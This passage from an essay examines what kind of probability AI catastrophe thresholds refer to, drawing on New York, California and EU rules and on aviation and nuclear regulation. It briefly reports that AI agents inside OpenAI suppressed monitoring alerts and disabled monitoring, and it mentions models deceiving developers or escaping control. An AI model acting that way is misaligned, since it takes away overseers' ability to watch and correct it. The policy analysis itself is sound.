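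New York's rules on reporting incidents contain a phrase that could refer to either physical chance or the probability that the evidence justifies. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, one kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". "Demonstrates" suggests that the deception reveals a danger that was already there. In that case, the physical chance need not have increased, since the model may have had the same tendencies the day before. But the probability that the evidence justifies has certainly increased.

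SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". The exception depends on both what the company believed and what its evidence supported. If a company says the catastrophic risk from its model is under 1 in 10,000 and believes it, but has overlooked results that support an estimate of 1 in 2,000, its statement was made in good faith but was not reasonable. If the statement was wrong only because of a flaw that nobody could have found, the exception protects the company.

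The exception would still have a use if the risk were just what the evidence supports, because a reasonable statement about the risk could still be false. Such statements often include factual claims, such as that a model can't do something, and a careful assessor can misjudge what the evidence supports. In any case, a company that assessed its evidence sensibly and honestly does not break this rule by getting a physical chance wrong.

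### "Unreasonable" depends on the cost of precautions

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have set a limit by forbidding large developers to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used "unreasonable risk" in a similar way. The New York amendments dropped the prohibition and, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), replaced "critical harm" with California's term "catastrophic risk".

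"Unreasonable" is an evidential word too, but it is not a threshold in the sense of a fixed limit. The classic formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss, or

B < P × L.

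Suppose a model has exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to 1,000 deaths. The expected loss is 0.1 deaths a year, so if preventing a death is worth $10 million, P × L is $1 million a year. A developer would be acting unreasonably if it refused to spend $200,000 a year on a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though its model was within the limit. But a somewhat higher risk might be reasonable if the model had great benefits and no affordable safeguard would help.

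The P in this formula has to be the probability a sensible person would have estimated beforehand. Otherwise, a barge owner would be negligent for ignoring a defect that nobody could have detected.

### "Deemed intolerable" at Seoul

The companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". The commitments don't specify who decides this, and neither did the UK government when it announced them, also using the phrase "deemed intolerable". The law firm Freshfields takes the commitment to mean that each company decides, with risks "deemed by it" to be intolerable. That is surely right, since the companies write the frameworks, although the commitments also call for input from governments and other trusted parties.

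The commitments let a company decide how much risk is too much, but that doesn't mean that the probability must be the company's own credence. Deciding how much risk is too much is different from deciding how much risk there is, just as a town council can set a speed limit without deciding how fast a particular car was going. The commitments treat these as separate tasks, because a company must also assess whether a model has breached its thresholds. That would be a strange thing to assess if the answer were whatever the company already believed. The commitments otherwise leave the kind of probability open. They allow companies to define thresholds by capabilities, by "estimates of risk" or by several other factors.

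### Does EU law make probability a property of the model?

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of ..." and the severity of that harm. The definition doesn't mention anyone who assesses the probability, and it doesn't include a word like "foreseeable". On its own, it suggests that the probability of harm is a property of the product, like its weight.

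The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more detailed. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. They then compare each risk with acceptance criteria set in advance. These criteria must usually include measurable tiers of capability, and may also include estimates of risk. Companies agree to proceed only if they determine that the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly describes companies estimating the risks "posed by their models".

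The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for errors in the assessment, such as testers failing to bring out everything a model can do. Like the margins that Koessler and colleagues discuss, it implies a true value that the estimate could miss, which seems to support reading "probability" as a physical chance.

However, the wording could at most refer to a property of the model together with its safeguards, its users and the rest of the world, not of the model alone. The same model poses a different risk on a public website than on a locked server, and the risk changes again if hospitals stockpile a vaccine.

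Foreseeability also reappears in the Act's definition of systemic risk. Emergo by UL, a consultancy for medical device makers, quotes the definition as including "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety and other interests. "Actual" effects have already occurred, so the uncertain effects it covers are those that somebody could reasonably have foreseen.

The Code's requirements for companies support the same reading. Companies have to use state-of-the-art methods, take account of specified kinds of information and justify their criteria. They may express an estimate as a range of percentages or just as a word such as "unlikely". A company that did all this carefully would have followed the Code even if it underestimated a physical chance, but a lucky guess would not comply. So the EU wording is compatible with companies trying to estimate a physical chance,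 but their duty is to reach the estimate that the evidence supports.

The ambiguity can change the result when a company applies its safety margin. In the earlier example, the assessor was 95% confident that a model's yearly chance of disaster was 1 in 100,000 but allowed a 5% possibility that it was 1 in 100. Someone estimating a physical chance might multiply the likelier value by five for safety and get 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit. The evidential probability is about 1 in 2,000, which is well over the limit even without a margin.

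The Act doesn't define "probability", and a court could settle the matter differently from the Code. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that the Code binds neither companies nor courts, but that, together with the Commission's guidelines, it is the most authoritative reading available without a ruling.

### Proving that a risk was above 1 in 10,000

If a law adopted the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and a government sued a developer for exceeding it, the case would involve a second probability, the standard of proof. This is how sure the judge must be that the developer exceeded the limit before ruling for the government. In most civil cases, the standard is "more likely than not", or above 50%.

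The government would have to show a more than 50% chance that *the risk* of the disaster was above 1 in 10,000. It would not have to show that the disaster itself was more likely than not. A judge could be 99.9% sure that no disaster will happen this year and still rule against the developer, because the remaining 0.1% is ten times the limit. Lawmakers can change either number separately. For example, a stricter standard of proof would raise the 50% without changing the 1 in 10,000 limit.

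The kind of probability in the rule determines what the judge needs to be more than 50% sure about. If it is the assessor's credence, the judge has to decide what the assessor believed, and the best evidence might be a private message in which they put the risk at 1 in 500. If it is a physical chance, the judge has to decide whether that chance was probably above the limit. If it is an evidential probability, the judge has to decide what figure the evidence justified.

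The last two can lead to opposite verdicts on identical evidence. Here are two cases in which the evidence leaves the judge unsure between two possible physical chances:

| What the evidence supports | Probability that the physical chance is over the limit | Evidential probability of disaster | Verdict if the limit is on physical chance | Verdict if the limit is on evidential probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
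| 60% that the chance is 1 in 1,000,000; 40% that it is 1 in 1,000 | 40% | About 1 in 2,500 | Developer wins | Government wins |
| 60% that the chance is 1 in 8,000; 40% that it is 1 in 1,000,000 | 60% | About 1 in 13,300 | Government wins | Developer wins |

In the first case, the physical chance is probably far below the limit, so the government fails to prove its case on the physical reading. But weighting the two possibilities gives

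0.6 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.4 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 2,500,

which is four times the limit. In the second case, the chance is probably just over the limit, but the weighted figure is under it.

The first case seems to me more realistic for AI, where experts often disagree about whether a danger is real at all. Under a limit on physical chance and the ordinary standard of proof, the court could disregard a 40% possibility that the model was ten times over the limit.

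The standard of proof still matters on the evidential reading, because the two sides can dispute what the evidence was. Suppose an employee testifies that she showed managers alarming test results before a release. The evidence justified a probability of 1 in 2,000 if it included those results, and 1 in 50,000 if it didn't. If the judge thinks she is 70% likely to be telling the truth, the court treats her account as fact and uses 1 in 2,000, rather than an average of the two figures weighted by how likely her account is to be true.

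### What Anthropic's draft bill would make the government prove

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

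The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court. Hashim, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), adds that the department would need its own detailed case, separate from an independent evaluator's findings, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to either of them. The limit therefore can't refer to a consensus estimate, because even if every evaluator agreed that a model was over it, the judge would treat their agreement only as evidence.

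"Foreseeable" has the same meaning here as in California, but "imminent" adds a further requirement. If it means that the disaster must be likely to happen soon, few models would qualify. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, spread evenly over the year, is about 1 in 120,000 a month. Even a model at 100 times the yearly limit would have about a 1 in 1,200 chance of contributing to the disaster in the next month. A terrorist who got a recipe for a weapon from a newly released model might also need many months to make the weapon.

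"Imminent" could instead mean that the danger is too urgent for ordinary enforcement. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, compared the proposed power to how courts handle urgent risks in workplaces and from chemicals. US workplace safety law lets a court act against a danger that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately", or before normal enforcement could remove it. The phrase "reasonably be expected" also refers to evidence. On this interpretation, Commerce might succeed by showing that a model had a dangerous capability and inadequate safeguards, without showing that anyone was about to misuse it. Cimino described the aim in similar terms.

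Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), which quotes Cimino's comments, rejects the comparison with workplaces because some AI disasters would be irreversible. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. This would leave the probability in the rule unchanged, but the model would be unavailable instead of available while the evidence was still incomplete. Cimino accepted that the bar can't be so high that the government never uses the power, but he thought courts should apply "a meaningful standard" to prevent abuse.

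The draft would also have the court consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the draft does not also instruct the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model. Commerce could therefore prove that the risk was foreseeable, imminent and large enough, and still lose if the judge thought the order would do too much harm.

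### What California has to prove against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI concerns a past event, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, says the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He also alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, misled the public about safety and became a "public nuisance" under state law, and he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any resulting profits (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

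To show that the break-in was foreseeable, California would have to prove that a reasonable developer with OpenAI's evidence would have recognised the danger of something like it. It would not have to prove that anyone could have predicted the target, or that a break-in was likely, since a reasonable developer takes precautions against many things that probably won't happen.

It is hard to keep hindsight out. Suppose that in June the evidence was evenly balanced between a 1 in 10 and a 1 in 1,000 physical chance of a break-in during the tests. The evidential probability was then about 1 in 20. A break-in is 100 times as probable if the chance was 1 in 10, so after it happened the evidence favours that possibility by 100 to 1. Anyone estimating the physical chance should now think it was almost certainly 1 in 10. But OpenAI didn't have this evidence in June, so the probability that matters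 for foreseeability is still about 1 in 20.

The same goes for some of Bonta's other evidence. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later OpenAI report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both are relevant to whether the danger continues, and so to whether a judge should order changes. But unless OpenAI had the underlying information by July, or should have had it, they don't help show that the July break-in was foreseeable.

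"Knowingly" is closer to the credence reading. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a public nuisance case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers had actually known of the hazard, though the plaintiffs could rely on circumstantial evidence. If the court takes the same approach to OpenAI, what people at the company believed will matter, but they could have known of a hazard without estimating its probability.

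OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This point may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. It could also help California, because a challenge that every lab had identified before July would be hard to call unforeseeable.

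## What did nuclear and aviation regulators take their probabilities to be?

Aviation and nuclear regulators use numerical limits on rare disasters, so they have had to decide what the numbers measure. In both industries, the underlying quantity is a physical chance, the rate at which a type of aircraft or a reactor would fail over a very long period of operation. Nobody can observe rates this low, so engineers calculate them from measurements and judgement. US nuclear regulators also specified how to turn uncertainty about the rate into a single figure, and their choice makes that figure an evidential probability.

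### One in a billion per flight-hour

US rules for large passenger aircraft require any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". A failure condition, such as the total loss of flight controls, is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually by destroying the aircraft. In its guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets "extremely improbable" as an average probability per flight-hour of about one in a billion or less. One aircraft flying continuously would take about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours.

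The current guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces this number to the British officials who certified Concorde. In the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours, and roughly estimated that 10% of these resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. Checking that all such hazards together stayed below one in 10 million was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

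1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

To show that a design meets the limit, engineers work backwards from the failure condition to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Suppose a part has a backup that can break unnoticed. If regular checks keep the chance that the backup is already broken to 1 in 1,000, and the main part fails once per million flight-hours, the aircraft loses both about once per billion flight-hours.

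Component failure rates are the best-measured inputs because manufacturers can count failures in tests and in service, but the FAA warns that these data are seldom precise enough for accurate estimates. It tells manufacturers to allow for the uncertainty conservatively, but it also accepts a result up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion.

The multiplication is also valid only if the two failures are independent. If 1 in 100 failures of the main part came from a fire that destroyed the backup too, fires alone would disable both parts once per 100 million flight-hours, and the total would be 11 times the limit. Engineers look for such common causes by studying where parts sit and what could damage them together, but they have to use judgement to decide whether they have found them all.

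The FAA leaves some hazards out of its probability calculations. It considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of crew errors, so analysts assume that pilots will respond correctly to a warning if it is recognisable and the response doesn't overload them. Engineers can't test complex software exhaustively, so the FAA relies on disciplined methods of specifying and checking it, which are stricter where a malfunction would do more harm. It exempts emergency evacuation equipment from the probability limit because evacuations vary too much to determine the probabilities, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

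Regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. Manufacturers can disregard a failure only if "any knowledgeable, experienced person" would conclude that it would not occur, and they may not use a probability calculation to show this.

The FAA wants the calculated probability to match the average rate at which the failure condition would occur over the whole life of every aircraft of that type. This is a frequency with a definite reference class, meaning the set of cases in which one counts it. But the FAA also defines "extremely improbable" in words, as "not anticipated to occur" during that time, which seems to be about what people should expect. The two definitions fit together reasonably well. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of ever occurring, so a sensible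 engineer would not anticipate it. (With 100 such conditions, the same engineer should expect about six catastrophes. The FAA stresses that its numbers are not goals for accident rates.)

A calculated probability of one in a billion isn't enough if "relevant experience indicates the failure condition can occur". The calculation is therefore evidence about a physical rate, and experience can outweigh it.

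### Kaplan and Garrick's "probability of frequency"

Nuclear risk analysts distinguished more explicitly between the rate and people's knowledge of it. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that the two main schools of probability were both right but used one word for two ideas. In their paper, "frequency" meant the result of a repeated experiment, even an imaginary one, and "probability" meant a state of knowledge.

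Kaplan and Garrick define the frequency of unexpected turbine shutdowns at a particular power plant as the average number per year if the plant ran for millions of years. Nobody will run this experiment, but they treat its result as an objective number. Analysts don't know the number, so they assign probabilities to its possible values. They start with general engineering knowledge and the records of similar plants, then use Bayes' rule to update on the plant's own record. Analysts can use the same method for accidents, and might say they are 90% confident that a disaster of a given size happens, on average, at most once in 100,000 years. Kaplan and Garrick called this the "probability of frequency".

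Kaplan and Garrick's frequency is a physical chance, and their probability is evidential, because they held that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same distribution. They cited a case in Los Angeles where somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. Before he knew about the snake, the man would have called reaching into the mailbox safe, while anyone who knew about it would have called it very risky. Kaplan and Garrick treated accident rates as facts independent of what people know, but concluded that risk itself is relative to the observer.

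George Apostolakis, another nuclear risk analyst, argued in 1990 that safety assessment needs only the subjective concept of probability. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) quote him as writing that there is "only one kind of uncertainty", which comes from not knowing whether a proposition is true. He considered distinctions between kinds of probability "merely for our convenience". An analyst who takes this view can still use an accident rate, but as part of a model of the plant. To that analyst, the probability of an accident next year and the probability that the rate has a particular value are both degrees of belief.

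If the rate is a fact about the plant, even a careful analyst can get it wrong. If it is only part of a model, the analyst can have a bad model or unreasonable beliefs, but there is no true rate to compare the estimate with. On either view, the weighted average of the possible rates is still, for rare accidents, very nearly the probability of an accident in the coming year, so a regulator can use that figure without choosing between the views.

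### The nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued safety goals in 1986, following recommendations from the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) noted that the goals had influenced regulatory decisions, although they were not a regulation. According to an NRC staff paper (1998), the Commission told its staff in 1990 to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough".

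One goal is for a nuclear plant to add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death. If other accidents kill about 1 in 2,000 Americans a year, the limit is 1 in 2 million a year. Another goal applies the same percentage to cancer deaths.

The chance of damage to a reactor is easier to estimate than the chance that a neighbour dies, so the NRC also uses limits on events earlier in an accident. According to lecture slides by Kadak (2008), these limits are 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. The core damage figure is the same as in the invented AI threshold, but the event is much less severe. The Three Mile Island accident, for example, melted about half the core but killed no one at the time.

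The health goals refer to annual averages. The NRC staff pointed out that risk can be substantially higher for short periods, such as during some shutdown operations, and suggested that such periods might need a separate goal. A yearly limit for AI would have the same problem, since a model could be very dangerous for a week after its release and still meet the limit over the year.

The 1986 policy also specified that the NRC would compare its health goals with *mean* estimates, partly for consistency with ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

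### Mean, median or 95th percentile?

Suppose analysts are unsure of a reactor's yearly accident rate. They often describe such uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve if one plots the rate on a logarithmic scale. On this curve, the rate is as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it. Let the median be 1 in 100,000 and the 95th percentile 1 in 10,000. The standard deviation of the rate's natural logarithm is then

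ln(10) / 1.645, or about 1.40,

and the mean is

1/100,000 × e^(1.40²/2), or about 2.7 in 100,000.

If the limit is 2 in 100,000, the reactor's result depends on which figure the rule uses:

| Figure | Value | What it means | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | The rate is equally likely to be above or below this | Yes |
| Mean | 2.7 in 100,000 | The probability of an accident next year, given what the analysts know | No |
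| 95th percentile | 10 in 100,000 | The analysts are 95% confident that the rate is no higher than this | No |

The analysts are about 69% confident that the rate is within the limit, so the reactor would also pass under the ordinary civil standard of proof if the limit applied to the rate itself.

The mean has two practical advantages. It gives the expected number of accidents, which a regulator needs to compare the benefits of a safety measure with its cost. Also, if accidents can start in several ways, the mean of the total rate is the sum of the separate means, which is not generally true of medians or percentiles.

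A rule that uses the mean limits the evidential probability of an accident, even though the analysts' uncertainty is about a physical rate. A rule that uses the 95th percentile limits the physical rate and requires 95% confidence that the reactor meets the limit. The percentile rule is stricter in this example, but the mean can exceed the 95th percentile when analysts are extremely uncertain. For a lognormal distribution, this happens once the 95th percentile is more than about 224 times the median.

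The mean depends heavily on the highest possible rates, which analysts usually understand least. In the example, about 40% of the mean comes from the highest 5% of possible rates. If the 95th percentile were 100 times the median instead of ten times, the analysts' best guess would still be 1 in 100,000, but the mean would rise to about 1 in 2,000, and 88% of it would come from the top 5%.

Kaplan and Garrick thought that no single number could convey a risk, and that analysts should present a whole family of curves. They also thought that whether a risk is acceptable depends on the costs and benefits of the alternatives. This is good advice for choosing between two reactor designs, but a pass-or-fail threshold also has to specify which feature of the curves counts. A threshold of "no more than 1 in 10,000 a year" does not specify this.

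### Borrowing the method for AI

Aviation and nuclear power have failure data for components, designs that stay the same for years, and long operating records, all of which frontier AI mostly lacks. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that developers "grow" AI models from data and computing power instead of assembling them from designed parts. Developers therefore have no blueprint from which to work out how a model could fail. A model's behaviour in a laboratory may also be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

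Nuclear power and frontier AI differ less in their accident records than they seem to. The US has about 95 working reactors, so if each had exactly a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage, the country would expect such an accident about once a century. Nuclear engineers can't confirm that rate by counting accidents any more than AI companies can confirm theirs. But the engineers do have decades of data on pumps, valves and minor incidents. They use judgement where they lack data, and for earthquakes they rely on panels of experts.

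In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue for borrowing the method anyway. They divide the risk of AI-assisted attacks into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage. They first estimate these factors for attackers without AI, then ask experts how much a model with a given score on a capability test would change them. The experts give a range as well as a best guess, and a computer draws thousands of values from the ranges to produce a distribution for the total risk. Because few people are experts on both AI and the relevant danger, Murray and colleagues also explore using language models to make the estimates.

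The argument for putting numbers on these factors is that companies already rely on judgements about them when they call a risk "low", and numbers make those judgements easier to criticise. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks and losses barely change, something in the model was probably wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of a "significant" rise is much harder to refute. Kaplan and Garrick did not see a lack of data as a reason to avoid probability, which they described as "the science of handling the lack of data".

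But the proposal doesn't specify which kind of probability to compare with a threshold. Murray and colleagues give two examples of what their method could produce. One is 90% confidence that *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion, which is a probability of a frequency, or something very like it. The other is a percentage probability that *actual* damage in a year will exceed some amount, which combines uncertainty about the rate with chance variation in a particular year. The invented threshold limits the chance of an actual event, so a company would need the second kind of figure to compare with it.

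A simple calculation shows how much the missing data matter. Suppose that, once every two years, a group seeks a model's help to kill over 1,000 people. The safeguards fail 1 time in 100, and a group that gets help succeeds 1 time in 100. The yearly rate is

1/2 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 20,000,

which is half the limit. These are median estimates, though. Testing might show that the true failure rate of the safeguards is very unlikely to be more than 1.5 times the estimate, while the other two factors could easily be several times too low. If their 95th percentiles are ten times their medians, and all three uncertainties are lognormal and independent, the 95th percentile of the result is 27 times its median. The mean is about 1 in 2,700, nearly four times the limit.

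Measuring the safeguards perfectly would only reduce the 27 to 26. The company's own tests therefore barely reduce the uncertainty, which comes from not knowing how many people want to commit mass murder and how competent they are. The FAA won't put a probability even on a trained pilot's mistakes, and the attackers are strangers who may be trying to get around the safeguards. But making the safeguards ten times as reliable would bring the mean down to about 1 in 27,000, whatever the company believed about the attackers. The method can therefore help the company decide what to improve even when the total is too uncertain to trust.

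Another difficulty is that harm could come from a route nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick anticipated this objection and proposed adding a category for "other" scenarios. They would estimate its probability with Bayes' rule, using the fact that nothing in the category had happened yet. This works better for an industry with thousands of reactor-years of operating experience than for an AI model released last month, because the estimate for the new model would depend almost entirely on the prior.

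Nuclear and aviation regulators never relied on numbers alone, which is the strongest objection to borrowing only their numbers. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combined probabilistic estimates with firm requirements, such as the rule that no single failure may bring down an aircraft. Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, likewise argued that quantitative assessment complements traditional safety methods and that peer review is essential to it. Touzet and colleagues think that today's opaque AI models can't provide comparable guarantees, and call for research on models that developers could prove safe.

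Regulators can set other kinds of firm requirements before they have such proofs. When the FAA could not determine the probabilities for evacuations, it required particular equipment and tests. An AI regulator could similarly require a company to keep its most capable models on secured computers, or to have a second safeguard in case the first fails, before calculating how much either would reduce the chance of 1,000 deaths.

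## Could the threshold refer to a physical chance?

If the threshold refers to a physical chance, then "1 in 10,000" is a claim about the world, and a company can get it wrong no matter how carefully it reasons. Philosophers have two main accounts of physical chance. One is that it is a long-run frequency, which a single model in a single year doesn't have. The other is that it is a tendency of a physical situation, which the model may have but nobody can measure. Testers can measure how often a model fails under fixed conditions, but getting from that rate to a yearly chance of 1,000 deaths requires assumptions that no test of the model can check.

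### Long-run frequency

The mathematician Richard von Mises spent decades developing the frequency account. His 1940 lecture *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* starts from a *collective*, an endless sequence of similar observations. In one of his examples, the observations record whether healthy 40-year-old men live to 41. The proportion who die varies only slightly in large groups, and in the idealised endless sequence it settles on a limit, which is the probability of death in that collective. The sequence must also be random, meaning that no rule based only on earlier results can select a part of it with a different limit. For the same reason, a casino's customers can't find a winning system.

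Von Mises insisted that no single event has a probability by itself, and he refused to discuss the probability that Napoleon existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes his view that "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us".

He would presumably have said the same about "the chance that this model contributes to a catastrophe this year". To give the phrase a meaning, a company would have to place the model in a collective, such as all frontier models released with similar safeguards, each followed for a year. The 1 in 10,000 would then describe the collective and not this model. Frontier models are also too few, and change too quickly, to give any reason to think the proportion would ever stabilize.

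One could instead imagine the same year happening over and over, much as Kaplan and Garrick imagined one power plant running for millions of years. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the philosopher David Lewis objected to defining chances this way. He argued that tossing a coin forever could produce countless different sequences, so no particular one is the sequence that would result, and even a fair coin might keep landing heads.

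Repeating a whole year also raises the problem of what to keep the same each time. If everything stays the same down to the last atom, and the laws of nature are deterministic, every repetition ends the same way and the frequency is 0 or 1. If some things vary, the frequency depends on which ones. For example, it will be different if terrorists' plans can vary than if only the model's answers can vary.

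### Propensity

Karl Popper held a frequency view before he developed the propensity account in the 1950s, according to *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* (Rosenthal, 2006). He wanted to make sense of claims about single events in quantum mechanics, such as the claim that a particular radium atom has a 1/2 probability of decaying within 1,600 years. He proposed that a probability is the tendency of a whole experimental arrangement to produce an outcome. A coin's chance of landing heads is therefore a property of the coin, the tosser and the table together.

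In Popper's early version, the arrangement had to be repeatable, and its propensity was a tendency to produce a certain frequency in the long run. Nobody can repeat a year of world history, so this version is hard to apply to the threshold for much the same reason as von Mises's account. But in a 1990 work, Popper attributed propensities to the whole physical situation at a particular time, so a one-off event can have one. The threshold makes sense on this later version. On 1 January the world, including the model, its safeguards, its users, the police and the hospitals, has some tendency to produce the disaster by the end of December. The model passes if the world's tendency to produce the disaster with the model's help is at most 1 in 10,000.

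Observation can hardly test such a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the philosopher Donald Gillies, who considers statements about single-case propensities untestable and calls them "metaphysical rather than scientific". A year without a disaster has a probability of 0.9999 if the model's risk is exactly at the limit, and 0.999 if it is ten times the limit. A safe year is therefore almost no evidence about whether the model exceeds the limit.

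Determinism is also a problem for reading the threshold as a physical chance. Lewis thought that in a deterministic world no event has a chance strictly between 0 and 1. If he was right and our world is deterministic, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would forbid exactly those models that will contribute to a disaster, and nobody could apply it beforehand. Other philosophers allow chances in a deterministic world by tying them to patterns in what actually happens. Carl Hoefer, for example, thinks a train can have a chance of being on time even if there are no laws of train punctuality. But AI disasters that kill 1,000 people, unlike late trains, don't happen often enough to form a pattern.

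### How a known chance should fix credence

Lewis accepted that single events have chances and admitted that philosophers may find the concept troublesome. He thought people understand chance best through its connection with reasonable belief, which he called the Principal Principle. If someone is certain that an event's chance is *x*, and has no evidence that bears on the outcome except through its chance, their credence in the event should also be *x*. In symbols,

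C(A | X and E) = x,

where C is a reasonable initial credence function, A is the event, X is the proposition that A's chance at a given time is *x*, and E is the person's other evidence.

Suppose someone is certain that a coin is fair, but learns that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. According to Lewis, their credence in heads should still be 50%. The record could affect their credence only by changing their mind about the chance, and by assumption it hasn't. Lewis granted that this certainty might be unreasonable. But if a reliable witness has seen the next toss land heads, their credence should be close to 100%, even though the chance just before the toss was 50%.

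When the chance is uncertain, the principle leads to a weighted average. In Lewis's example, someone gives 27% credence to a chance of 50%, 22% to a chance of 35%, and 51% to a chance of 80%. Their credence in heads should be

0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62.

By the same reasoning, a 5% possibility that the chance of disaster was 1 in 100 led to a credence of about 1 in 2,000, even though the chance was probably only 1 in 100,000. If a company knew the physical chance, it would normally not matter whether the threshold limited that chance or the company's reasonable credence, but nobody knows it. A company can also sincerely and reasonably believe that the risk is 1 in 20,000 when the physical chance is different.

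Lewis also stressed that chances change over time. Someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each turn might have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. That chance might fall to 26% by 11:30 if they stray, then rise to 78% by 11:45 if they get lucky. Lewis thought that when people mention the chance of something happening in a period, without saying when that chance is assessed, they usually mean the chance at the start of the period.

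A yearly AI threshold must also specify when the chance is assessed. Suppose thieves have a 1 in 100 chance of stealing a model this year, and the disaster has a 1 in 500 chance if they succeed and no chance otherwise. On 1 January the disaster's chance is 1 in 50,000, which is within the limit. If the thieves succeed in June, the chance rises to 1 in 500, which is 20 times the limit. On Lewis's usual reading, the model was still within its limit for the year, because the January figure already included the possibility of a theft. A regulator would presumably still want a new assessment after the theft.

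### Which cases should one count?

Anyone who estimates a chance from past cases has to choose a reference class. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the proportion of people who live to 80 differs among men, non-smokers and philosophy professors, and one man can belong to all three groups. Narrowing the class to people more and more like him doesn't solve the problem, since it eventually contains only him.

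Similarly, a new AI model belongs to the class of all software, the class of all frontier models, and the class of models that could help someone make a biological weapon. A company that wants a low figure can choose a large class with many harmless members, such as customer service chatbots, while a critic can choose a class too small for its record to prove anything.

Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other interpretations of probability have versions of this problem. For example, someone who believes in repeatable propensities has to decide which features of an arrangement must recur for it to count as the same arrangement. Hájek's partial solution is to treat conditional probability as basic, so that a disaster has a chance only *given* certain conditions.

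This advice is useful for people who write thresholds. The FAA does something similar when it averages a failure rate over the whole life of every aircraft of a type. An AI threshold could specify the model version, its safeguards, and a period of public access, such as 12 months. That would make clear which chance the threshold limits, but it wouldn't provide any past cases to estimate that chance from.

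### When the estimate changes the risk

The chance of an AI disaster may depend on the published estimate, because companies, governments and attackers can respond to that estimate. A pump, by contrast, fails at about the same rate whatever engineers publish about it.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of contributing to the disaster if everyone carries on as normal. If its developer publishes any figure above 1 in 10,000, governments and the developer will take precautions that reduce the chance to 1 in 20,000. Otherwise, everyone will carry on as normal. The developer therefore cannot publish a true figure, because publishing 1 in 5,000 would reduce the chance to 1 in 20,000, and publishing 1 in 20,000 would leave it at 1 in 5,000.

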